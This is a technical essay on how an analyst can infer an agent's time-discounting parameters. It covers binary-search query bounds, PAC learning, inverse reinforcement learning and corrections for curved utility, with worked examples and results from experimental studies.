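| Upper limit A | Indifference point when α = A | C | Queries needed | Widest cell allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.67 | 9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 52.38 | 441 | 16 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 50.25 | 40,401 | 22 | 0.000025 |
| 1,000 | 50.02 | 4,004,001 | 29 | 0.00000025 |

As α rises, the ratio approaches 1/2 and the curve becomes almost horizontal. All agents with α between 100 and 1,000 have indifference points within a quarter of a unit of one another. C has no upper limit if α has none.

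Other questions do not solve the problem. If the analyst fixes a payoff due immediately, at date 0, and varies one due at date t, the ratio is 1 + tα. This is a straight line with slope t, so C is finite, at 1/t, but the ratio grows without bound as α increases, so M is infinite. If the fixed payoff is due at date 1 and the varying one at date 2, the ratio is (1 + 2α)/(1 + α). This never exceeds 2, so M is finite, but the curve again flattens as α increases, so C is infinite.

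A short argument shows why the analyst cannot have both. Let θ and θ′ be any two admissible parameters. Then

|θ − θ′| ≤ C·|r(θ) − r(θ′)| ≤ C·M

The first inequality is the definition of C. The second holds because discount weights are positive, so both ratios lie between 0 and M and cannot differ by more than M. If both constants are finite, the parameter range is therefore no wider than C·M. The exponential family with consecutive dates exactly meets this bound, since δ covers a range of width 1 and C·M = 1.

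Chase and Prasad define hyperbolic discounting for every α above 0 and state that the family fits the conditions of their proposition. Their conference version repeats the statement without bounding α. By the inequality above, the statement is false unless α has an upper limit. A better algorithm would not remove the need for this limit. By the counting argument in the previous section, any strategy needs at least log₂(L/2ε) queries for a parameter range of length L, and here L is infinite.

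The error is easy to repair, most simply by assuming that α is at most some A. This bound can be large, because the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of A. The general model of preference learning in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) avoids the problem in this way, by assuming that the distance between any two parameters is bounded.

Another repair is to measure the error on a different scale. Let u = 1/(1 + α), which is the agent's weight for date 1. As α goes from 0 to infinity, u goes from 1 down to 0. For dates 1 and 2, the ratio becomes 1/(2 − u), and

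|u − u′| = (2 − u)(2 − u′)·|r − r′| ≤ 4·|r − r′|

Now M = 1 and C = 4, and nine queries are enough to find u to within 0.01 for every hyperbolic agent. The analyst estimates very large values of α less precisely. This has little effect on predictions of choices between payoffs at date 1 or later, because agents with α = 100 and α = 1,000 weigh those dates in almost the same proportions.

The exponential family can run into the same problem if the analyst changes the scale of the parameter. Cueva writes the exponential weight as 1/(1 + i)^t, where the rate i can be any positive number. The agents are the same as before, but i has an infinite range, so a search for i to within a fixed tolerance needs an upper limit, just as a search for α does.

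### What happens when the analyst assumes the wrong family

Suppose the agent discounts hyperbolically with α = 0.1, but the analyst believes the agent discounts exponentially. At date 0, the agent is indifferent between 100/1.1 = 90.9 units immediately and 100 units one period later, so the analyst concludes that δ = 0.909. With a delay of 30 periods, the agent would be indifferent at 100/(1 + 3) = 25 units, and the analyst would conclude that δ = 0.25^(1/30) = 0.955.

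| Delay in periods | Sum now that the agent values as much as 100 later | δ the analyst infers from this delay | Sum now predicted by δ = 0.909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 0.909 | 90.9 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 0.922 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 0.933 | 38.6 |
| 30 | 25.0 | 0.955 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.976 | 0.007 |

In both searches, the agent answers truthfully, the bracket closes on the correct indifference point, and some δ matches that point exactly. More queries at the same delay only give a more precise value of a δ that does not describe the agent. The error appears when the analyst predicts choices at other delays. An analyst who measured at one period expects the agent to give up 100 units in 30 periods for any immediate sum above 5.7, but the agent will not accept less than 25.

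The opposite mistake also makes the estimate depend on the delay. If an exponential agent has δ = 0.909 and the analyst assumes hyperbolic discounting, a delay of one period gives α = 0.10 and a delay of 30 gives α = 0.55.

Some behavior fits no value of δ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe an agent who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise in the next period for a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 in the period after that. The agent discounts hyperbolically with α = 1, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The whole plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One period later, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent doesn't exercise. An exponential agent would buy the membership only if δ were above 0.59, and would then exercise.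 An analyst who asked the hyperbolic agent about a delay of one period would infer δ = 0.5 and predict that the agent never buys the membership.

The choice of discounting family matters for inverse reinforcement learning because, as Skalse and Abate point out, most work in that field assumes exponential discounting. Even an analyst with the right family may need a more precise estimate of the discount factor than expected if it will be used in a further inference. In their paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who assumes the wrong discount factor has no guarantee of inferring a reward function close to the true one, however small the error in the discount factor. This is a worst-case result and does not show that large errors in the inferred reward function are common.

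### Testing the family with a second delay

An exponential agent's inferred δ is the same at every delay, and so is a hyperbolic agent's inferred α. An analyst can therefore test whether an agent fits the assumed family by measuring at a second delay and checking whether the parameter stays the same.

One more query at a longer delay can show whether the agent discounts exponentially or hyperbolically. Suppose seven queries have shown that the agent with α = 0.1 values 100 units in one period at between 90.6 and 91.4 units now. Then 100 units in 30 periods must be worth between 5.2 and 6.7 now if the agent is exponential, and between 24.4 and 26.2 if it is hyperbolic. The analyst offers a choice between 15 now and 100 in 30 periods. An exponential agent takes the 15, and a hyperbolic agent waits.

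The second delay has to be well away from the first. For a delay of two periods, the exponential family predicts an indifference point between 82.1 and 83.6, and the hyperbolic family predicts one between 82.9 and 84.2. The two ranges overlap, so the analyst might need a more precise first measurement before any offer could separate the families.

The result of this test is not conclusive about families that the analyst has not considered. A quasi-hyperbolic agent, whose preferences have two parameters, can match the hyperbolic agent at delays of 1 and 30 periods if β is about 0.95 and δ about 0.956. A third delay of 10 periods separates them, because the quasi-hyperbolic agent is indifferent at about 61 and the hyperbolic agent at 50. In general, the analyst needs more delays than the family has parameters. Otherwise, some member of the family may fit the data even if the family is wrong.

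Psychologists routinely find indifference points at several delays and fit a curve through them. For people, a hyperbolic curve usually fits better than an exponential one, though not by a wide margin. In *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, the hyperbolic curve accounted for an average of 79.5 percent of the variance in participants' indifference points for a reward of $100, and the exponential curve for 73.5 percent. For $10,000, the figures were 69.9 and 65.6 percent. *Discounting Behavior in Problem Gambling* describes the pattern behind such results, in which the measured discount rate is higher for a reward due in one year than for the same reward due in three. The inferred δ in the table above likewise moves closer to 1 at longer delays.

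The right family can depend on the task. In the experiment in *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, exponential discounting earned the largest total reward. A fit with a general formula that includes both families classified 14 of the 20 participants as purely exponential and three more as nearly so. An analyst would have to test the family again in each new setting.

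Measuring at more delays does not always show which discounting formula is right, because different formulas can produce nearly the same curve. Cueva reanalyzed an experiment that measured the discount weights of 67 people at six delays between three months and four years. He compared exponential discounting with two two-parameter formulas: a general form of hyperbolic discounting, and constant sensitivity, which also allows impatience to increase with delay. Both fitted the pooled data better than the exponential formula did, but their curves were almost indistinguishable. Constant sensitivity scored best on three standard statistical criteria, while the hyperbolic form scored best on a fourth, which penalizes a formula for the range of patterns it can fit. When Cueva simulated hyperbolic agents with noisy answers, the three standard criteria identified the right formula only about 60 percent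 of the time, compared with more than 99 percent for the fourth. Which formula is right hardly matters for predicting choices within the measured range of delays, but it matters much more outside that range.

A parameter can also change between delays for reasons other than the wrong family. *Quantitative Models of Discounting* (2024) describes a participant whose indifference points generally fell as the delay grew, but jumped notably between one day and one week. It lists possible reasons for irregular data, including inattention, misunderstanding the task, and one mistaken answer early in a sequence of adjusted offers. A participant might also be thinking about a medical bill due at a particular time. Before rejecting a family, the analyst should repeat some of the questions and check that the answers stay the same.

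Some agents may fit none of the usual families. *Utility Engineering* found that a hyperbolic curve closely matched the indifference points of OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o, while an exponential curve fitted poorly. But its main analysis excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) estimated how often language models choose a later payoff as the delay and the extra reward for waiting vary. Most models' choices did not change steadily in the expected direction. A binary search could still return a number for such a model, but that number would not be a discount parameter.

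## Learning the same parameter without choosing the questions

Binary search requires the analyst to choose every question, which many analysts cannot do. They may have only a record of choices that people made for their own reasons, such as which loans they took and which they turned down. Chase and Prasad measure how much this control helps by comparing binary search with two settings in which the questions are random. The agent answers every question in the first setting, while the analyst decides which ones the agent answers in the second. An analyst who can only observe an agent's choices has less control than in either setting.

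### Random questions, all answered

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, pairs of plans arrive at random from a distribution the analyst does not know, each with the agent's choice. The analyst must predict the agent's choices on new pairs from the same distribution. "Approximately correct" means the predictions are wrong for at most a share ε of new pairs. "Probably" allows for a small probability p that the analyst misses this target, because an unlucky sample may contain little information.

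The number of answers needed depends on how varied the agents in the assumed family can be. There are 2^n ways to answer n either-or questions. If the family contains an agent for every one of these patterns, it "shatters" the n questions, and the answers to some of them reveal nothing about the others. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest n for which the family shatters some set of n questions. According to a 2016 theorem by Steve Hanneke that Chase and Prasad cite, the best possible learner needs a number of answers proportional to

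(1/ε) · (VC dimension + log(1/p))

Suppose the analyst knows only that the weights fall over time. The agent chooses between 99 units at date 1 and 100 at date 2, then between 99 at date 2 and 100 at date 3, and so on up to date T. The agent takes the 99 whenever the later date has at most 99 percent of the earlier date's weight. The weights can fall by a different proportion at each step, so any pattern of answers is possible, which means the family shatters all T − 1 questions. Chase and Prasad show that its VC dimension lies between T − 1 and T + 1.

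An exponential agent gives the same answer to all T − 1 questions because its weights fall by the same proportion every time. A hyperbolic agent's weights fall by a smaller proportion each time, so it may switch from taking the 99 to waiting, at most once. Other questions distinguish more finely between such agents, but the VC dimension of each of the three standard families still grows only like the base-2 logarithm of T.

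### Counting sign changes

The proof turns each question into a polynomial. Subtract plan y from plan x, date by date, and call the differences f₁ to f_T. After dividing through by δ, an exponential agent chooses x exactly when

f₁ + f₂δ + … + f_Tδ^(T−1) ≥ 0

Suppose x pays 21 at date 1 and 100 at date 3, while y pays 100 at date 2. The polynomial is 21 − 100δ + 100δ², which equals zero at δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.7. Agents with δ below 0.3 or above 0.7 choose x, and those in between choose y. A random question can therefore have several thresholds, whereas a binary search question, which compares two single payoffs, has at most one.

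A polynomial of degree T − 1 can cross zero at most T − 1 times. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the answers to n questions can therefore change at most n(T − 1) times in total, which allows at most n(T − 1) + 1 patterns. To shatter the questions, the family must produce all 2^n patterns, so

2^n ≤ n(T − 1) + 1

Each additional question doubles the left side of the inequality and adds a fixed amount to the right. With 100 dates, nine questions satisfy the inequality (512 against 892) and ten do not (1,024 against 991). The exponential family's VC dimension is therefore at most 9, while that of general discounting is at least 99.

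Chase and Prasad show that the dimension does grow with log T by constructing n questions that produce every pattern of answers. They order the 2^n patterns so that each differs from the next in a single answer, and spread the changes along the range of δ. They then choose each question's polynomial to have zeros where the answer to that question has to change. This works whenever 2^n ≤ T − 1.

The same argument applies to the hyperbolic family, because multiplying every weight by all the denominators leaves polynomials in α of degree T − 1. The quasi-hyperbolic family has a second parameter, β. By Chase and Prasad's count, β adds at most n new patterns for each existing one, which with 100 dates raises the limit on the VC dimension only from 9 to 14. For all three families, a known algorithm can find in polynomial time parameters that fit the observed answers.

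### Random questions, some answered

An analyst who receives questions at random can need far fewer answers by skipping any question whose answer can already be predicted. Suppose earlier answers have shown that δ lies between 0.75 and 0.875, and the next question offers 30 now or 100 next year. An agent with any δ in that range would wait, so the analyst can skip the question. If the offer were 80 now, the analyst would ask, because the answer would narrow the range. The rule of asking only when the answer is still uncertain is called the CAL algorithm, after David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner. Learning theorists use the term stream-based selective sampling for the setting, in which questions arrive one at a time and the learner decides whether to ask each one.

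How much the rule saves depends on how quickly useful questions become rare as the analyst's estimate approaches the truth, which the disagreement coefficient measures. For each R, the definition considers all agents who differ from the true agent on at most a share R of the questions. It then divides the share of questions on which at least two of these agents disagree by R. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all R. If it is small, the analyst soon stops needing most of the answers.

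The coefficient depends on the distribution of questions, and Chase and Prasad could not calculate it in general. They therefore constructed a distribution for which they could. In their distribution, each question has T − 1 switching values, the values of δ at which the preferred plan changes, and these are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two agents whose discount factors are a distance d apart give different answers when an odd number of switching values lies between them. The probability of this is

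(1 − (1 − 2d)^(T−1)) / 2

Agents within d of the true δ disagree about a question if any switching value falls in the interval of length 2d around δ. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − 2d)^(T−1), exactly twice the probability that two agents d apart disagree, so the coefficient is 2. Chase and Prasad's printed formula for an even number of switching values can become negative, so it can't be a probability, but a direct calculation again gives 2.

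With this coefficient, the CAL algorithm needs about log T · log(1/ε) answers, ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. But the analyst still has to wait for useful questions to arrive. Once the remaining agents differ from the true one on at most 1 percent of questions, only 2 percent of new questions are worth asking.

The distribution is also very unlike an ordinary set of choices. With 100 dates, the preferred plan changes 99 times as δ rises from 0 to 1. Simple questions, such as whether to take 80 now or 100 next year, never appear when there are three or more dates, because they have only one switching value. The result shows that large savings are possible, but an analyst with real data can't use it to predict how large they will be.

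The next table compares the three arrangements for an exponential agent, 100 dates and ε = 0.01. The numbers use base-2 logarithms and set all unknown constants to 1, so they are only orders of magnitude.

| Arrangement | Growth in the number of answers | Rough number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, all answered | (1/ε) · log T | Hundreds (660) |
| Random questions, analyst picks which to have answered (special distribution) | log T · log(1/ε) | Tens (44) |
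| Analyst writes every question | log(1/ε) | Fewer than ten (7) |

### The three counts use two kinds of error

The comparison in the table is not quite fair because ε is defined differently for the two methods. For random questions, it is the share of choices that the analyst mispredicts, while for binary search it is the distance between the estimated and true parameters.

An estimate can be close to δ and still predict choices badly. In the special distribution, an analyst whose estimate is off by 0.01 mispredicts 1 percent of choices if there are two dates, about 8 percent if there are ten, and about 43 percent if there are 100. Guessing by coin toss would get 50 percent wrong. So seven queries can produce an estimate that meets the guarantee but is almost useless for predicting these choices.

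To mispredict at most 1 percent of choices with 100 dates, the analyst needs to know δ to within about 0.0001. Binary search then takes 14 queries instead of seven, and with 1,000 dates it takes 17. The query count therefore grows with the logarithm of T when the analyst uses the same measure of error throughout, although Chase and Prasad call the absence of T from the query count the main feature of their algorithm. Binary search still needs far fewer answers than the 44 and 660 in the table.

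Chase and Prasad reply that a close enough estimate mispredicts only a small share of any population of choices. Their argument uses continuity of measure. As the estimate approaches the true parameter, the set of mispredicted questions shrinks, and so does its probability. This describes only the limit and gives no rate, so an analyst can't use it to decide whether an error of 0.01 is small enough.

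The argument also holds only if exact ties have probability zero. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.8 only chooses between 80 now and 100 next year, and breaks ties by taking the 80. An estimate even slightly above 0.8 wrongly predicts waiting every time. The mispredictions don't matter much here, since the agent is indifferent.

Good predictions do not guarantee a good estimate of δ. If every question offers 10 now or 100 next year, all agents with δ above 0.1 wait. The analyst can predict their choices perfectly while knowing only that δ is above 0.1. PAC learning is therefore better suited to predicting more choices of the same kind than to estimating the parameter itself.

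### Watching an agent whose rewards are known

When an analyst only watches an agent, the questions may not even be random, because the agent's surroundings determine which choices it faces. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi give a small example in *What is Your Discount Factor?* (2024). An agent chooses between a reward of 0 now followed by 1 in every later period, and a reward of 1 now followed by nothing. The first stream is worth δ/(1 − δ) and the second is worth 1. They are equal at δ = 1/2, so the choice shows only whether δ is above or below 1/2, however many times the analyst watches the agent make it.

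The paper studies a more general setting called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the rewards for those actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A policy lists the agent's action in every state. The analyst knows the rewards and probabilities, sees the whole policy, and looks for the discount factors that would make that policy optimal.

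Richard Smallwood showed in 1966 that the discount factors from 0 up to but not including 1 divide into a finite number of intervals, each with one policy that is best throughout. The policies for neighboring intervals differ in only one state. Suppose an agent can take 40 now or wait. After waiting one period, the agent can take 60 or wait again and receive 75.

| Discount factor | Best action at first | Best action after one wait |
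|---|---|---|
| Below 0.667 | Take 40 | Take 60 |
| 0.667 to 0.8 | Wait | Take 60 |
| Above 0.8 | Wait | Wait |

An agent who waits once and then takes the 60 has a δ between 0.667 and 0.8, and nothing in this environment could narrow that range further.

In a large environment, listing every policy is hopeless. With 100 states and 10 actions in each, there are 10^100 of them. The algorithm developed by Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues avoids this by using Smallwood's result that neighboring policies differ in one state:

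1. List every policy that differs from the observed one in a single state. In the large environment there are 900.
2. For each, find the discount factors at which it is worth exactly as much as the observed policy. This means finding the zeros of a polynomial.
3. Keep the values at which the observed policy is the best one, and sort them.
4. Test a discount factor between each pair of neighboring values, and one above the highest. If the observed policy is best there, keep the whole interval.

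For the agent who takes the 60, the two alternative policies give the values 0.667 and 0.8. The observed policy is best at a test value of 0.733 but not at 0.333 or 0.9, so the algorithm returns the interval between 0.667 and 0.8. In other environments it may return several separate intervals, because the same policy can be best for low and high discount factors but not for those in between.

The range grows if the agent doesn't choose perfectly. Suppose the analyst assumes only that the agent's policy achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible value in every state. Waiting once and then taking the 60 is now compatible with any δ from 0.6 to about 0.889, a range more than twice as wide as before.

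A changing environment can partly make up for the analyst's lack of control. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents with δ = 0.9 whose rewards and transition probabilities changed over 20 stages. At each stage they computed the interval of δ compatible with the agent's policy and kept only the part that overlapped with all earlier intervals. With 10 or 100 states, the final interval was 0.90 to 0.90 after rounding. With 20 states it was 0.87 to 0.90, and with 50 it was 0.87 to 0.91. The simulations assume that the agent finds the best policy for each stage before the next change, and that the analyst sees the whole policy.

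### When the rewards are unknown too

In binary search, the analyst sets the payoffs. Someone who watches people shop or save usually has to infer both what each option is worth to them and how they discount future payoffs. A shopper who never stocks up during a sale may be impatient, or may dislike storing things.

Economists study this problem with dynamic discrete choice models, in which people make repeated choices that affect their later options, and computer scientists study it as inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they share a basic difficulty, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. Researchers usually address this by fixing part of the reward function in advance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete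 Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of assigning a reward of zero to an outside option, such as buying nothing.

That remedy does not reveal the discount factor. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study quasi-hyperbolic agents who correctly foresee their own future impatience. They fix the reward of one option at zero and suppose that the analyst knows exactly how often the agent chooses each option in each state. They prove that for any β and δ, some set of rewards reproduces these choices perfectly, so more data of the same kind cannot help identify the parameters.

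The analyst can use an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some change in circumstances affects an option's future consequences but not its immediate reward. Abbring and colleagues apply this idea to margarine purchases. A rival brand's price shouldn't change how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today, but it may help predict future prices, which matter to a household that expects to become loyal to whatever it buys. If the household responds to the rival's price as the model predicts for a forward-looking buyer, the analyst can use the size of the response to learn about the household's discounting. An earlier analysis of the same data, which assumed exponential discounting, estimated δ at 0.41 per week.

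Each restriction gives one polynomial equation in β and δ. Two suitable restrictions leave a finite number of possible pairs, possibly more than one. With two periods of data, β and δ appear only as a product, so the analyst needs at least three periods to separate them.

Even then, β and δ are hard to separate in practice. Abbring and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each with a million agents who had β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. With the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both parameters. With ordinary sampling variation, the estimates spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4, so the product was fairly precise but the separate values were not. This happens because β and δ are interchangeable in all but one term of the equations. An analyst who can write the questions avoids this problem by asking people to compare payoffs at dates 1 and 2, which gives βδ, and then at dates 2 and 3,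 which gives δ.

Abbring and colleagues conclude that studies of present bias should look for evidence closer to preference reversals. They suggest studying people who choose to restrict their own future options, for example by locking away savings. Someone who expects to be tempted later has a reason to do this even if it brings no immediate benefit.

Differences between agents can also help identify their rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider agents whose actions have linear effects and whose rewards are quadratic. If two such agents have the same rewards but different discount rates, their policies together determine the rewards up to a constant, whereas one agent's policy would not be enough.

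Skalse and Abate also prove a limit for agents who do not discount exponentially. Even an analyst who knows the discount function and has unlimited observations cannot, in general, learn enough about such an agent's rewards to identify the best policy for that agent. These agents may not do what they would have wanted in advance, as when someone pays for a gym membership and then stays home.

### When the agent is still learning

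All these methods assume that the agent already knows which actions are rewarding. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, and an analyst who treats the early choices as settled preferences will draw the wrong conclusions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an analyst can infer in such cases. They leave out discounting and try to recover only the rewards. The analyst sees the agent's actions but not the reward the agent observes after each one.

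One of their models is a "no-regret" agent. It may make mistakes, but the average reward it loses per step, compared with always taking the best action, approaches zero over time. The analyst can do almost as well by assuming that the agent's latest action is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, this strategy loses at most one unit more in total than the agent does.

The analyst can't learn how good the other actions are, though. Suppose the agent takes the same action every time. That action may have a reward of 1 while all others have 0, or all the actions may be equally good. The agent has no regret in either case, and the analyst sees the same behavior. However long the analyst watches, any prediction will be badly wrong in at least one case.

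The other model is a Boltzmann agent, which takes better actions more often but still takes worse ones occasionally. An observer can calculate the differences in reward from these frequencies. Suppose an agent settles into taking three actions 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. If the parameter that controls the agent's sensitivity to rewards is 1, the first action's reward is ln(60/30), or 0.69, higher than the second's, and the second's is ln(30/10), or 1.10, higher than the third's.

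Early choices distort these frequencies because the agent's own estimates of the rewards are still wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the distortion fades if the agent learns quickly enough. If the agent's total error grows like the square root of the number of steps, the analyst's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so its average error per step approaches zero. The analyst must know the sensitivity parameter, and the guarantee applies only after the agent has tried every action. The guarantee is also weak when some actions are very rare, because a small error in a tiny frequency produces a large error in the estimated reward.

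## When value is not proportional to the payoff

An analyst who writes the questions can set how much money each option pays, but not how much the agent values that money. Chase and Prasad assume that value is proportional to the payoff, so their guarantee holds for payoffs measured in utility, the value the agent places on what it receives. But real questions offer payoffs in units such as dollars or days without pain. In *Discounting Behavior*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) point out that discount rates apply to flows of utility, not flows of money.

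### How curved utility misleads the search

Economists often write the utility of x units of money as x^σ. If σ = 1, utility is proportional to money, as the basic method assumes. If σ is between 0 and 1, each additional unit adds less than the one before. Suppose the analyst fixes a payoff ρ due in one year and searches for the immediate payoff b that an exponential agent values equally. The agent is indifferent when

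b^σ = δ·ρ^σ, and therefore b/ρ = δ^(1/σ)

The search converges to δ^(1/σ) instead of δ. Suppose an agent has δ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. 100 units have a utility of 10 now and 9 if delayed by a year. Since 81 units now also have a utility of 9, the agent is indifferent between the two, and the analyst concludes that δ = 0.81. The annual discount rate, 1/δ − 1, is the return the agent demands for waiting a year. The analyst estimates it at 23 percent, but it is 11 percent. After ten queries, the analyst believes that δ lies between 0.8096 and 0.8105, and more queries would narrow this range around 0.81 without bringing it closer to 0.9.

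The table shows the size of the error for other values of σ when δ = 0.9.

| σ | Sum now worth 100 in a year | δ the analyst infers | Annual rate the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.9 | 0.949 | 5% |
| 1 | 90.0 | 0.900 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 87.7 | 0.877 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 81.0 | 0.810 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 70.4 | 0.704 | 42% |

Measuring at a second delay can reveal a wrong discounting family, but it does not reveal this error. Over k years the ratio is δ^(k/σ), which equals 0.81^k for this agent, so every delay gives the same wrong δ. Larger payoffs don't help, because ρ cancels. Sun (2023), in *Measuring Preferences Over Intertemporal Profiles*, notes that choices between single dated payments cannot separate a discount rate from even one curvature parameter.

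Curvature can make a hyperbolic agent appear not to discount hyperbolically. If α = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and the earlier payment is immediate, the analyst infers an α of 0.21 from a delay of one period, 0.30 from a delay of ten and 0.50 from a delay of thirty. Because the inferred α changes with the delay, the analyst would wrongly reject hyperbolic discounting.

The wrong δ still predicts the exponential agent's choices between single payments, but it fails when an option pays on more than one date. Suppose the agent can have 100 now, or 40 now and 40 next year. The analyst, assuming linear utility and δ = 0.81, values the two payments at 72.4 and expects the agent to take the 100. But the agent's utility is 10 from the 100 and 6.3 + 5.7 = 12 from the two payments, so it takes the two payments.

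### Measuring attitudes to risk and correcting for them

The analyst can find σ by asking about lotteries that pay out on a single date, so that discounting does not affect the answers. Under expected utility theory, an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For the agent with σ = 0.5, a 50 percent chance of 100 has utility 0.5 × 100^0.5 = 5, the same as 25 for sure. The analyst can find this sure amount, called the lottery's certainty equivalent, by binary search. Solving 25^σ = 0.5 × 100^σ then gives σ = 0.5, and raising the earlier estimate to the power σ gives 0.81^0.5 = 0.9, the true δ.

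The two searches together still take few queries, but an error in σ carries over to δ. If the analyst estimated the certainty equivalent as 30, the estimate of σ would be 0.58 and that of δ would be 0.886. The correction also requires that the agent follow expected utility theory and use the same utility function for choices about risk and time.

*Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) applied this idea to Danish adults, using multiple price lists. Each row of the list for risk offers a choice between two lotteries, one with two similar prizes and one with two very different prizes. The chance of the larger prize rises from row to row in both lotteries, and the row where someone switches to the riskier lottery indicates the curvature of their utility. A statistical model then estimates curvature and discounting together. *Estimating Time Preferences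 from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) reports that the Danish data give a discount rate of 25.1 percent a year with linear utility and 10.1 percent after correcting for curvature.

*On Measuring Time Preferences* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2013) reports an even larger effect of the correction in an experiment with 58 students. With linear utility, the estimated annual discount rate was 102 percent. The students' lottery choices gave a σ of 0.549, and estimating σ and the rate jointly lowered the rate to 47 percent. The simple formula gives the same rate, since 2.022^0.549 = 1.472.

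People spend a prize alongside their other money, so the analyst must also decide how much other spending to add to the prize before calculating its utility. For the Danish estimates, Andersen and colleagues added 118 kroner, the average daily consumption in Denmark. This choice can affect the estimate, and the analyst cannot infer the right amount from the answers.

### Varying the chance of winning instead of the prize

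The analyst can avoid measuring utility by keeping the prize fixed and varying the probability of winning it. Let w be the agent's ordinary spending, s the prize, p the chance of winning it now, and q the chance of winning it next year. The agent is indifferent when

p·u(w + s) + (1 − p)·u(w) + δ·u(w) = u(w) + δ·[q·u(w + s) + (1 − q)·u(w)]

Subtracting (1 + δ)·u(w) from both sides leaves

p·[u(w + s) − u(w)] = δ·q·[u(w + s) − u(w)]

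The square brackets contain the same extra utility, which cancels, so δ = p/q. An agent who finds a 45 percent chance of the prize now as good as a 50 percent chance next year has δ = 0.9, whatever the shape of its utility function. The guarantee holds again because expected utility is proportional to the probability of winning. The analyst can fix q, run the binary search on p between 0 and q, and treat p/q as the weight ratio.

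Laury, McInnes and colleagues (2012), in *Avoiding the Curves*, tested this idea on 103 students at Georgia State University. In their probability list, the sooner option was always a 50 percent chance of $200 in three weeks. The later option was $200 in twelve weeks, with a chance that rose from 50 to 64.7 percent over 20 rows. The same students completed a standard list, which varied the sums of money, and a list of lotteries. The standard list gave an annual discount rate of 55.5 percent if utility was assumed to be linear, and 14.1 percent when corrected with the lottery choices. The probability list gave 12.2 percent without any correction.

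The probability list doesn't depend on ordinary spending if that spending is the same on both dates. But the jointly estimated rate rose to about 20 percent when Laury and colleagues assumed ordinary spending of up to $10 a day.

The method still relies on expected utility theory. If people distort probabilities, the analyst measures the ratio of the distorted probabilities instead of p/q. The distortion cancels if it is proportional over the range the questions use, which is one reason Laury and colleagues kept their probabilities between 50 and 65 percent. They estimated a distortion parameter of 0.996, where 1 means no distortion, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.80 to 1.19.

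More worryingly, many students were willing to wait for almost nothing. Three ten-sided dice determined the winner, and according to the instructions in *Avoiding the curves*, the later option in the second row won on 501 of the 1,000 possible numbers instead of 500. Of the 77 students who did not switch back and forth, about a third changed to the later option at this row, which implies a discount rate of at most 1 percent. Some of them may have compared the probabilities and ignored the dates. Laury and colleagues ran a second experiment with 75 students and a cover sheet that stressed the dates. About 30 percent still showed a discount rate below 1 percent, and the average rate was 11.3 percent. Inattention to the dates is therefore a less likely explanation, but it is still possible.

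### Letting people split their payments

Price lists force people to take all the money on one date. An agent with linear utility doesn't mind, but an agent with curved utility would often like some on each date. Andreoni and Sprenger let people choose the split themselves, in what they call a convex time budget. Suppose every unit the agent gives up now adds g units next year. An agent with utility x^σ and σ below 1 chooses payments in the ratio

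(payment now) / (payment next year) = (δg)^(−1/(1−σ))

An agent with δ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 has 100 units to divide between now and next year. If g = 1, the ratio of the amount taken now to the amount taken next year is 1.235, so the agent takes about 55 now and 45 next year. If g = 1.25, the ratio falls to 0.790, and the agent takes about 50 now and 63 next year. Raising g by a factor of 1.25 lowers the ratio by a factor of 1.25², so 1/(1 − σ) = 2 and σ = 0.5. Either split then gives δ = 0.9. An agent with σ close to 1 would react much more sharply, moving nearly all the money to the later date once the return made waiting worthwhile.

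Andreoni and Sprenger gave 97 students at the University of California, San Diego, 45 such budgets, each with 100 tokens to divide between a sooner and a later date. They estimated annual discount rates between 25 and 35 percent, depending on the statistical model. Their main estimate of σ was 0.92, much closer to linear utility than estimates from lottery choices usually are. About 70 percent of the choices put all the tokens on one date, and 36 students never split their tokens.

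Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger used both corrections on the same 58 students. The convex budgets gave an annual rate of between 63 and 74 percent and, in the simplest model, a σ of 0.947. A person with this σ would accept as little as $9.62 for sure instead of an even chance of $20 or nothing, while a person with the σ of 0.549 from the lottery choices would accept as little as $5.67.

| Study | Rate with linear utility | Corrected by lottery choices | Other method |
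|---|---|---|---|
| Andersen and colleagues, Danish adults | 25% | 10% | |
| Laury and colleagues, 103 students | 56% | 14% | 12% (probability of a prize) |
| Andreoni and colleagues, 58 students | 102% | 47% | 63–74% (convex budgets) |

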